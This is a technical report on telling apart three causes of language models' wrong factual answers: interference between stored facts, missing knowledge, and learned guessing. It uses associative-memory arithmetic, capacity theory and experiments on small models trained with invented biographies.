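# How to tell whether a language model's factual error comes from interference or from missing knowledge

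## Three causes of the same wrong answer

Large language models learn many facts about the world by learning to predict the next piece of text. In closed-book recall, a model answers a factual question from its weights alone (the billions of numbers set during training), with no document in the prompt and no search tool. Models often get such questions wrong in fluent, confident prose, and researchers loosely call these errors hallucinations.

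These errors have at least three causes. In absent storage, the weights hold no usable trace of the fact. In interference, or crosstalk, the weights hold the fact, but other stored facts keep the model from retrieving it. In learned guessing, the model answers from general regularities, such as where people with a certain kind of name usually come from. The wording of the answer rarely shows which cause produced the error.

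### How a transformer looks up a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector. A vector is a long list of numbers, which you can picture as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and then a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, reworks the vector at each position separately.

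*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic account of lookup. The researchers disabled parts of the computation in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on sentences the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, the MLPs add many of the entity's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. In later layers, attention at that position uses the relation to extract the attribute that completes the sentence. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced the share of entity-related words that the researchers could read from the entity's vector by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Stopping the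 final position from attending to the entity in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

The outline has held up better than the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention modules contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve a given fact. Llama needed about six layers on average and Qwen about eight, often with gaps between them, and in roughly four cases out of five a second set of layers could do the same job. They call the picture of facts sitting in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". So inspecting one location can't show whether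 a model has stored a fact. Both groups studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results describe successful lookups, and any conclusion about failed ones is a further inference.

Researchers often describe this machinery as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector for what the question asks, say a person together with "birthplace", and the value is the vector for the answer. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise the MLPs as effectively a key-value database. The comparison needs one correction, because an ordinary database gives each record its own slot and a transformer keeps a huge number of pairs in the same weights. It has more facts to represent than it has dimensions, so it uses directions that partly overlap. This is superposition. When two keys overlap, looking up one of them also brings back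 a little of the other's value. Usually that little is harmless. (A theoretical account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) puts more of the work into the geometry of the learned representations and less into brute-force memorised pairs.)

### One wrong birthplace

Take an invented person, Liesbeth Korvander, a minor nineteenth-century botanist born in Turku, Finland. A user asks a model where she was born, and the model answers "Amsterdam".

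Interference could produce this answer if the training text included Korvander's biography a few times and the weights hold the pair that leads from her to Turku, but also a much stronger pair for Liesbeth Korvaan, an equally invented famous painter from Amsterdam. The names share most of their letters, and the two keys overlap. The lookup returns a mix of Turku and Amsterdam, and Amsterdam, the competitor, scores higher. In a similar example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, but the model's final layers favour Elon Musk. The competitor can also be another fact about the right person. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) extracted attributes that the question was not about, which in Korvander's case might be the city where she taught. Interference can even yield an answer that is true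 of nobody. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes how two or more stored facts in associative-memory models can merge into a plausible state that matches none of them.

Under absent storage, the model has no stored link between Korvander and Turku for a competing answer to override. Korvander may never have appeared in the training text, or she appeared once and the model did not learn the fact, or it learned the fact and later training overwrote it. The model still has to produce some next token. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also derive a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining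 is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Learned guessing requires no information about Korvander. A model can answer "Amsterdam" because her name looks Dutch and Amsterdam is the best-known Dutch city. Models learn links between spelling patterns and nationality and apply them to names they have never seen, an effect that *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) uses. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that the phrasing alone can be enough. For example, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London so often follows "was born in". Zucchet and colleagues found that small models trained on artificial biographies learned the general statistics of birthplaces and employers before any facts about individuals. According to Kalai and colleagues, later training leaves the guessing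 habit in place partly because most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

Guesses are also right quite often, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact. A model that places Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden may have stored the fact or may have guessed it from her name. *E-BERT* (2019) documented the same pattern in the early model BERT, which predicted people's native languages from how their names sounded. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 questions that earlier work had treated as facts GPT-2 XL recalls, and judged that the answers to 510 of them likely relied on such shortcuts.

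The three causes can combine. If the model never stored Turku, that explains why it didn't give the right answer, but not why it answered Amsterdam. It may have guessed Amsterdam from the name, or it may have drawn on what it stored about the painter, in which case a neighbouring fact produced the wrong answer without blocking the right one. Alternatively, the weights may store Turku, but so weakly that the guess outweighs it.

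Rarity also does not help to tell the three causes apart, because all three affect obscure people most. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat rare concepts much like concepts that do not exist, which is consistent with absent storage and guessing. But the strongest models tested in 2026 stored most rare facts and had trouble recalling them (discussed below). *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that a fact's frequency in training text helps to predict whether a model stores or recalls it, but that frequency does not explain why a model that can answer the component questions picks the wrong entity in a richer prompt.

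### Is the fact stored, and did other facts block it?

It follows that a diagnosis has to settle two separate questions. Is the fact stored? If it is, did other stored facts block it?

It is easier to show that a model has stored a fact than to show that it hasn't. If some fair rewording of the question brings out "Turku", and luck is an unlikely explanation, the weights hold the fact. Failing to bring it out is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because a stored fact that no prompt can reach looks the same as a missing one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) concede this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and define knowledge by whether a prompt can elicit it.

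Establishing that the painter blocked the right answer requires more evidence, namely that the model answers "Turku" when the painter's influence is weakened and nothing else is changed. Most studies don't test this. They show that the model stores a fact but failed to give it, and such a recall failure can happen without a competing fact.

A model can fail to recall a fact it has stored because the question asks for it in the wrong direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig, the Boardwalk club, but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In terms of keys and values, training built a key for the band, but the question supplies the club. Likewise, a model might have stored Korvander's birthplace and still fail to answer "Which nineteenth-century botanist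 came from Turku?"

The prompt can also cause a wrong answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed irrelevant sentences in front of simple factual prompts. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, though neither prompt suggested another capital. The information about the subject that the researchers could measure inside the models stayed effectively unchanged. They traced part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, which turned partly towards the irrelevant words and drew less support for the right answer from the question. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related effect when they opened the prompt with a few sample questions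 and false answers. A model then made errors on facts that it otherwise gave reliably. This report uses "interference" for a disturbance that comes from the weights, so it treats these prompt effects as a separate cause.

### Errors that are none of the three

Before any of this applies, a test has to rule out some duller explanations.

The training text may have been false. If a genealogy website gave Korvander's birthplace as Amsterdam and the model learned it, then storage and recall both worked, but the source was wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that large training corpora inevitably contain errors and half-truths, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) lists memorised false information among the possible sources of confident errors. Outdated text causes the same problem for facts that change, such as who runs a company, but is less of a risk for birthplaces.

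The question may be ambiguous. There may have been two Liesbeth Korvanders, or the questioner may have wanted a country rather than a city. To avoid such ambiguity in their test set, which they built from Wikipedia, Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change over time, checked every question against web search for a second valid answer, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed. This reduced about 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150.

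Finally, the grader may be wrong. Turku's Swedish name is Åbo, and a string-matching grader would mark "Åbo" as an error. *HACK* is open to this problem because it counts any answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer as a hallucination. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the grader, with a separate label for answers at a different level of detail ("Finland"), and found that graders built on two different companies' models agreed 98.2% of the time. Both graders could still make the same mistakes.

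### What the existing labels cover

Researchers have coined several pairs of terms for these errors. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding failure from recall failure. *HACK* labels a hallucination HK− if the model lacks the knowledge and HK+ if the model has it. Kim and colleagues divide confident errors into confabulations and semantic illusions. Each pair is defined by how a model responds to a set of prompts, and the set differs from paper to paper.

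| Label | What the researchers observe | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure (Calderon and colleagues) | The model cannot supply the fact even inside its original passage, and fails on questions about it | Absent storage; false training text; a stored fact that the passage does not bring out |
| Recall failure (Calderon and colleagues) | The model supplies the fact inside the passage but fails on at least one of four questions, even when it can reason first | Interference; a reversed question; other trouble with access |
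| HK- (Simhi and colleagues) | Direct questions consistently fail to bring out the right answer | Absent storage; false training text; a fact that stays blocked |
| HK+ (Simhi and colleagues) | Direct questions bring out the right answer, but an equivalent prompt brings out a wrong one | Derailment by the prompt; interference |
| Confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | No tested rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer or an admission of doubt | Absent storage; false training text; a fact that stays blocked |
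| Semantic illusion (Kim and colleagues) | At least one of those variations brings out the right answer | Any kind of recall failure, including interference; a lucky guess |

The labels roughly track whether the model stored the fact, but none of them isolates interference. If interference from the painter prevents the model from recalling Korvander's birthplace under every wording, the error counts as HK- or as a confabulation, as do errors about facts the model never saw. If one wording retrieves the birthplace, the same error counts as a semantic illusion. Learned guessing has no separate row because it can produce the wrong answer in any of the rows.

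### Why the cause matters for the repair

*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) recommends larger models or broader training data for facts that a model never encoded. For facts the model encoded but cannot reach, the paper points to further training after the main run and to methods applied at question time, such as letting the model reason before it answers. Retrieval, which puts documents found by a search into the prompt, supplies a missing fact without retraining, but it adds needless work when rewording the question would have brought out the fact. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that the model needed outside knowledge. Most of those, 11% of the 91, had never checked whether the error went away under a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to discourage guessing by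 no longer penalising "I don't know".

A repair aimed at the wrong cause can also do harm. Suppose a developer wrongly decides that the model has no knowledge of Korvander and trains it further on a batch of obscure botanists. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new individuals rapidly corrupted what their small models had stored about the old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports controlled experiments with invented place names, in which the damage grew with the overlap between new names and old, while the answers attached to the names mattered little. The new batch might well include other botanists named Liesbeth, and that overlap could make the damage worse.

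## What a model of overlapping memories predicts

Interference is easiest to study in a memory simple enough to analyze by hand. Theorists mostly use the linear associative memory, a single matrix that stores many key-value pairs on top of one another. It shows how a memory can return a different fact from the one requested even though both are stored, and which observations would differ if the requested fact had never been stored. It can't predict how often a real language model errs, because a transformer has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them.

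### One rare fact and one common neighbour

Fact i has a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a strength sᵢ, which measures how firmly training wrote the pair into the weights. Keys and values are vectors of length 1. The memory W adds all the pairs together:

W = s₁v₁k₁ᵀ + s₂v₂k₂ᵀ + s₃v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Here v₁k₁ᵀ stands for a grid of numbers that turns the key k₁ into the value v₁. A question enters as a vector q, and the memory returns

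Wq = s₁(k₁·q)v₁ + s₂(k₂·q)v₂ + s₃(k₃·q)v₃ + …

The quantity k₁·q is the overlap between the key and the question. It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a question about fact 1, the first term is the signal and the rest is crosstalk. The model scores each candidate answer by the overlap between that answer's value vector and Wq, and picks the answer with the highest score.

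In this example, the memory stores two facts. Liesbeth Korvander, an obscure botanist, is from Turku (strength 1), and Liesbeth Korvaan, a famous painter, is from Amsterdam (strength 3). Their keys overlap by 0.4. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume the vectors for Turku and Amsterdam are at right angles, so each town's score is its fact's strength times the overlap between that fact's key and the question.

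A plain question about Korvander's birthplace matches her key at 1 and the painter's at 0.4. Turku scores 1 × 1 = 1 and Amsterdam scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the model answers Amsterdam. Suppose a rewording that mentions botany matches Korvander's key at 0.95 and the painter's at 0.25. Turku then scores 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 and Amsterdam scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the model answers correctly because the rewording reduced the crosstalk much more than the signal.

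If the weights never held Korvander's birthplace, the strength of that fact is 0. Amsterdam is then stronger both times, 1.2 to 0 and 0.75 to 0. The table adds an intermediate strength and a column showing what happens if someone deletes the painter's fact.

| Strength of Korvander's fact | Plain question: Turku / Amsterdam | Reworded question: Turku / Amsterdam | Plain question, painter deleted: Turku / Amsterdam |
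|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1.2 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.2 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0 | 0 / 1.2 | 0 / 0.75 | 0 / 0 |

The answer to the plain question is Amsterdam in every row. So a neighbour's answer shows that the neighbour's fact is strong, but not whether the right answer is in the weights. The reworded question retrieves Korvander's fact only if that fact's strength exceeds about 0.79. Below that, both questions get wrong answers whether the fact is stored or missing, and only deleting the painter distinguishes the two cases.

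The size of the gap also matters, because language models turn scores into probabilities and often sample from them. If Turku and Amsterdam were the only candidates, a gap of 0.2 would give Amsterdam about 55% of the samples and Turku 45%. A missing fact leaves Turku with a score of 0, the same as every other town the model might name. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal that Turku scored only slightly below Amsterdam, which a single answer would not show.

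### Where the strengths come from

The strengths of 1 and 3 were picked by hand. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) worked out what strengths training would produce. They started from an empty memory with random keys and values and took one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. After that step, each fact's strength is roughly its frequency in the training data.

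Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The most common facts therefore add a little interference to every lookup, which hides any fact whose frequency is far below 1/√d. If the ith most common fact has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), one step recovers about d^(1/(2α)) facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, so fewer facts are recovered when frequencies fall more steeply. With d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, one step recovers about ten facts.

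A model can also get a fact wrong because it has not been trained on it. A training batch of size B is unlikely to include facts ranked beyond about B^(1/α). With a batch of 1,000 and the same α, that cut-off falls near rank 100. So after one step the memory recalls roughly the top ten facts. Most of the next ninety were in the batch but can't be recalled because of crosstalk, and most of the rest were not in the batch. Someone who checked only whether the answers were right would see a single group of failures from rank ten onwards.

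The training method shifts these boundaries. Muon, a newer optimiser, amplifies the weak directions in each update, and in the same setting it recovers about d^(1+1/(2α)) facts in one step if the batch is large enough. For d = 1,000 that is around 10,000 facts, a thousand times as many, with the same fact frequencies and number of weights. The difference shrinks with more steps because, once the memory recalls a common fact, that fact largely drops out of the updates and leaves room for rarer ones. In a simplified analysis, both methods approach a capacity of about d² facts. Frequency therefore determines the order in which facts become retrievable, but it doesn't reliably predict their final strengths.

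Overlap can also make facts harder to learn during training. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence and map it to a label. Using fewer dimensions stores more facts per weight but increases the overlap between tokens, so the model needs more examples to learn the task. With long sequences, it cannot both reach the best possible capacity and learn from the smallest possible training set. If overlap keeps the model from learning a fact before training ends, overlap is the original cause of the error, but any test of the finished model would show that the fact is not stored.

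### A thousand facts at once

In the Korvander example, a single strong neighbour caused the error. A large memory can also lose a fact when no neighbour is especially strong or close, because small amounts of crosstalk add up.

For example, suppose a model stores N = 1,000 random key-value pairs, all of strength 1, in d = 100 dimensions. When the model looks up one fact, each of the others raises or lowers the score of any given wrong answer by about 0.01, which is a key overlap of about 0.1 times a value overlap of about 0.1. A thousand such contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. In general, the standard deviation of this total is √N/d.

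The correct answer scores about 1, and the highest of its 999 rivals usually scores about the same, even though an average rival scores only 0.32. This is because the largest of a thousand draws from a bell curve usually lies a little over three standard deviations above the mean. The correct score also varies by about 0.32, so each lookup has a roughly even chance of returning the correct answer.

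Errors of this kind look different from Korvander's. The winning wrong answer comes from a stored fact about an entity that doesn't particularly resemble the one in the question. Deleting a single fact barely helps. Most facts contribute about 0.01 to any rival answer's score. Deleting the winner's own fact typically lowers its score by about 0.1, and another rival is then often close enough to take its place. An experimenter who removes the obvious competitor and still gets a wrong answer has therefore ruled out interference from that competitor, but not the combined interference from many other facts.

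Random vectors almost never produce a neighbour like Korvaan. An overlap of 0.4 is four times the typical size for random vectors in 100 dimensions, and it would be even rarer in the thousands of dimensions of a real model. Strong neighbours arise because models represent similar names and similar people in similar directions, which the random-vector theory leaves out.

The linear memory also only ranks stored answers, so it cannot produce the merged answers mentioned earlier. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* compares two designs that can blend stored patterns. In the more common design, patterns that merge into a blend can no longer be retrieved, while the paper's new design keeps every original retrievable alongside the blends. So even an answer that merges two facts doesn't show whether the original facts can still be retrieved.

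### How many facts fit

Simply adding up the pairs, as W does above, is called Hebbian storage, and it is wasteful. In 2026 two groups worked out how much better the best possible matrix could do. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used methods from statistical physics on a simplified version of the problem, in which each key has its own separate set of wrong answers. They found that the largest number of pairs p satisfies

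p log p / d² = 1/2

where the logarithm is natural and d is very large. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved the same limit for the original problem, in which all keys share the same answers. Below the limit some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair. Above it, almost certainly none does, however cleverly someone builds it. For Hebbian storage the corresponding figure is 1/8.

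The logarithm appears because the correct answer must outscore the highest-scoring of p rivals, which lies about √(2 log p) standard deviations above the mean. Each added fact increases the crosstalk and adds another rival that could score high by chance. Setting the highest rival score, about √(2p log p)/d, equal to the correct answer's score of 1 gives the formula.

For d = 100, the formula gives a limit of about 755 pairs, or about 230 for Hebbian storage. But it is exact only as d goes to infinity, and convergence is slow, so these figures don't rule out storing the 1,000 pairs of the worked example. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, backed by simulations, under which 1,000 pairs need only about 90 dimensions. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained memories of up to 500 dimensions held more pairs than the formula's limit. A better matrix of the same size could therefore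 probably hold all 1,000 facts, even though the simple sum gets them wrong half the time.

It would do this without reducing the crosstalk. Giorlandino and colleagues trained a memory with 150 dimensions and plotted all its scores. The scores of wrong answers still formed a bell curve, much as they do in Hebbian storage, but training had moved the correct scores into the far right tail. The theory predicts that below capacity, correct scores cluster just above the level that the highest wrong score usually reaches. In Hebbian storage they scatter widely, so some have far more margin than they need while others fall short. The proof by Barnfield and colleagues builds a good memory in a similar way. It uses most of the dimensions to store every fact by the Hebbian method, then uses a small reserved block to correct only the facts whose margins are too thin.

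Crosstalk is about as large when the model answers correctly as when it fails, so finding other facts active during a lookup is, by itself, weak evidence that interference caused an error. The relevant measure is the margin between the correct answer's score and its best rival's. In a nearly full, well-trained memory, all these margins are small, so a slight change in the question could lose a fact or recover it. This effect of changing the question is an inference from the score distributions, since neither group tested altered questions.

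### A scaling law that fits the picture

These formulas suggest that a language model's recall should improve with more dimensions, which should lower the noise, and that it should be better for more frequent facts, which should have stronger signals. We can't calculate a commercial model's capacity from them.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for this pattern in scholarly references. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked titles, authors, years and venues against bibliographic databases, and agreed with human raters in 94.4% of cases. The main analysis used 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 were dense, meaning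 that they use all their weights for every token. The researchers fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. The fit explained 60% of the variance (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounted for 42% and topic frequency added 18%. On this curve, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as moving to a topic with about 1,600 times as many papers.

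Correct references from larger models were also more obscure. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-parameter base model was 806. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

A signal-to-noise account predicts all of this, but a memory without crosstalk could produce the same curve. Suppose a model stores a fact perfectly once it has seen it T times and otherwise stores nothing, and that T is lower for larger models. If the kth most common fact on a topic with S papers appears about S/k times in training, the model stores S/T facts about the topic. Doubling the number of papers or halving T doubles the number of facts stored. In the derivation by Smith and colleagues, interference enters only as a threshold that falls as models grow,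 and T can serve as that threshold. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) cites an earlier, similar proposal in which smooth overall progress emerges from learning separate skills, a few common and most rare.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with the sigmoid "rather than uniquely selecting it". They also note that the number of papers on a topic reflects both how often its facts appeared in training and how many facts there are to learn, that they had no access to the training data, and that larger models are often trained on better data. Some of the weakest answers look like learned guessing. When Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references on political science, eight were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. The score averages such answers with citations of real papers that have one wrong detail. The study also did not check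 whether a model that failed to list a paper could have recalled it in response to a different question. It shows that model size and topic frequency predict recall, but not whether the facts a model fails to recall are missing or blocked by interference.

### Why a small memory accepts false claims

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that a memory of limited size should produce some confident errors even with perfect training. A confident wrong answer may therefore have no specific cause, such as a strong neighbouring memory or a habit of guessing.

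In this setting, only a small random set of a vast number of plausible claims is true. The model must give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true, and the penalty (log loss) rises steeply for confident mistakes. The claims have no pattern to learn, so the model can only memorise. It has seen every true claim, whereas the lower bound by Kalai and colleagues concerned arbitrary facts that a model had seen too rarely to learn.

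Guo and Li show how best to assign confidence when a model has too little memory to separate all the true claims from all the false ones. The best strategy gives every true claim the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of 0, and the remaining fraction q the same high confidence as the true ones. Cautious alternatives, such as forgetting some facts or giving doubtful claims a middling score, are not optimal. Middling scores for false claims would add to the penalty without saving memory, because the model saves memory only by leaving some false claims indistinguishable from true ones.

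The fraction q of false claims accepted depends only on memory. Each true fact takes log₂(1/q) bits, so a memory with 10 bits per fact accepts about one false claim in a thousand. In one of the paper's experiments, the claims were 13-digit numbers, of which 10,000 were "true". At 10 bits per fact, an optimal memory would accept about ten billion false numbers, a million for each true one. No confidence threshold can remove them without also rejecting all the facts.

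Trained networks matched the prediction approximately. Small transformers that memorised random letter strings gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. In a sample run, the score distributions carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the model made. The excess was 14% to 22% when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the 13-digit numbers or on real book identifiers.

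The theorem is about recognising claims rather than recalling answers, but it carries over to Korvander if we imagine the model judging a thousand claims of the form "she was born in this town". At 10 bits per fact, about one false town would on average look as convincing as Turku. The weights would hold her birthplace, yet the model could still get it wrong without confusing her with a painter. In the thousand-fact memory above, about one rival similarly reaches the level of the right answer. Crosstalk may therefore be how a real network makes these errors, but the theorem is stated in bits and would hold for any other mechanism too. High confidence in a wrong answer is thus no evidence that a particular competitor caused the error.

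The theorem also assumes ideal conditions. In practice, facts have patterns, many appear too rarely in training for a model to learn them, and training rarely finds the best use of memory. A given error could therefore still come from forgetting or from ordinary guessing, and the theorem can't be used to determine which.

### What each cause predicts

The same arithmetic can also produce learned guesses. Suppose the memory holds 50 people with Dutch-sounding names who were born in Amsterdam, each with strength 0.2 and a key overlap of 0.1 with Korvander. Each person adds only 0.02 to Amsterdam's score, but together they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as Turku gets from Korvander's own fact. The model then behaves as if it had learned that people with such names come from Amsterdam. In a linear memory, a guess from a general pattern is therefore crosstalk from many facts that agree. Guessing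 and interference from a single fact still need different tests, because a guess should extend to any new name of the same kind, while interference from the painter should affect only people whose keys are close to the painter's.

The table shows what to expect from each cause acting alone. The last column assumes that the weights do not also hold the right answer.

| Test | Interference | Absent storage | Learned guessing |
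|---|---|---|---|
| Small models whose facts are known | The model loses a learned fact as overlapping facts grow stronger, and regains it when they go | Removing other facts never brings out the right answer | The model gives the same answer for invented entities of the same kind |
| Source of the wrong answer | Often a well-known neighbour; with diffuse crosstalk, any stored fact | Anything, including a neighbour | The usual answer for that kind of name or wording |
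| Repeated samples | The right answer appears more often than chance | The right answer appears only by chance | The usual answer dominates |
| Different phrasings | Some restore the right answer | None does, apart from lucky hits | The answer follows the name or the sentence pattern |
| Different models | They share an error if they share a strong neighbour | Errors scatter, unless a guess fills the gap | They tend to share the usual answer |
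| Cues | A cue that fits the entity better than its neighbour brings out the answer | A cue helps only by narrowing the options | A cue moves the guess, whether or not it leads to the truth |
| A document that states the answer | Corrects the error | Corrects the error | Corrects the error |
| Internal states | A probe finds the right answer, and weakening the competitors restores it | A probe finds no trace, and weakening one competitor exposes another wrong answer | Weakening the influence of the name changes the answer without bringing out the right one |

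The document row is the same in all three columns, so a correct answer after retrieval provides almost no evidence about the cause. In the other rows, the first two columns are the hardest to tell apart, because there is no sharp boundary between a very faint trace and no trace.

In the thousand-fact memory, the right answer for a fact stored at full strength typically scores higher than 99.9% of competing answers. At a tenth of that strength, it scores higher than about 62%, and for a fact that was never stored, about 50%. Overloading the memory has a similar effect on facts stored at full strength. According to a formula from Barnfield and colleagues, if 10,000 facts share the 100 dimensions under Hebbian storage, the right answer typically scores higher than 84% of competing answers, and with a million facts, 54%. Partway through training, facts just beyond the reliably recalled ones can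 also have any probability from chance level to near certainty, as Kim, Nichani and colleagues note.

You can't tell 62% from 50% on a single question, because crosstalk moves any one fact's rank by much more than that difference. But over about forty faint facts, the right answers' average rank would be further above 50% than luck could easily explain, even though the model got nearly all of them wrong.

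## Small models whose stored facts are known

Averaging over forty faint facts requires knowing which facts the model saw in training, and almost nobody knows this for a commercial model. Researchers therefore invent several thousand people, assign each one random attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and train a small model on the resulting biographies. They then know how often each fact appeared and which people never appeared, and they can choose how similar any two names are. Because the facts are random, the model can't infer them from general knowledge, and researchers can easily calculate the score expected from guessing.

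An experimenter can also use invented facts to test for interference directly, by training the same model twice, changing only the competing facts between runs, and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

### Seen, stored and recalled

Even in these experiments, researchers know what they showed a model, but that isn't quite the same as what it stored. To measure the difference, Lu and Zhang (2026, *What the Loss Curve Misses*) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. Some people's biographies appeared once, others twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. In one version, the model read only these biographies. In another, the biographies of 20,000 people made up about 7% of a billion tokens of text, and the rest came from educational web pages.

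A model of about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in the mixed text. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. If Korvander's biography had appeared five times in that text and the model gave the wrong birthplace, the most likely explanation would be that it had not stored the right one, even though the text included it.

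Lu and Zhang mainly studied the effects of training with coarser arithmetic, which takes less computing power. They compared a 4-bit format with the usual 16-bit one. To reach the same recall, the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures on biographies alone and 1.52 times as many in web text. This gap would have been hard to detect with standard measures, because the models' overall prediction loss differed by only 0.5% and 2%, respectively.

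The researchers then ran the 4-bit models with 16-bit arithmetic, without changing the trained weights. The two factors fell to 1.26 and 1.30. On a logarithmic scale, the delay in web text shrank by more than a third. Some of the facts that the models had failed to give must therefore have been in the weights, but rounding errors during lookup kept the models from recalling them. Searching for a rival fact would not explain these failures.

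### False confidence arrives with knowledge

Invented biographies also show when different kinds of error first appear. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained learned general statistics before facts about individuals. In between, their performance plateaued at the score of an ideal guesser who knows only how common each birthplace or employer is. The plateau coincided with the formation of the attention circuits that recall depends on, and it was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. A model on the plateau can only guess from general statistics, so its errors come from missing knowledge.

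The researchers also asked the models about people who were not in the training text. The models began giving specific, overconfident false answers about these people at the same time as they learned facts about the people in the text. Missing knowledge still caused these errors, because the weights had never held anything about anyone missing from the text.

The linear memory suggests one reason. A strong fact about somebody else can supply the answer, as in the worked example where Korvander's own fact had strength 0, but a model on the plateau has not stored any such facts yet. Zucchet and colleagues raised the related possibility that adding people pushes their keys closer together, but did not test it.

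Whether a model goes through the guessing stage depends partly on the optimiser. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, analysed a simplified attention model that has to combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as capital. Under plain gradient descent with S subjects and R relations, the model takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn what the subject contributes as what the relation contributes. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, it takes about twice as long. In between, the model has learned that the answer should be a capital, but not which country's. An idealised version of the Muon optimiser nearly removes the gap. With an idealised version of Adam, another common optimiser, the result depends on the vectors that represent the words, and the order can even reverse. If training stopped partway through that reversed order, the model would tend to answer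 with a different fact about the right subject.

### Too many facts about one person

Models that have finished training can make the same mistake if they are too small. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each, or 65,536 facts. Each relation paired the subjects at random with answers from the same pool of 4,096.

According to their theory, training places all 16 of a subject's answers in that subject's embedding, the vector that represents it on entry to the model. The MLP then only has to select the requested answer. The researchers tested this by freezing a trained model and giving its subjects new embeddings that encoded a fresh set of random facts. The MLP retrieved a substantial share of the new facts without retraining, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old subject-answer pairs.

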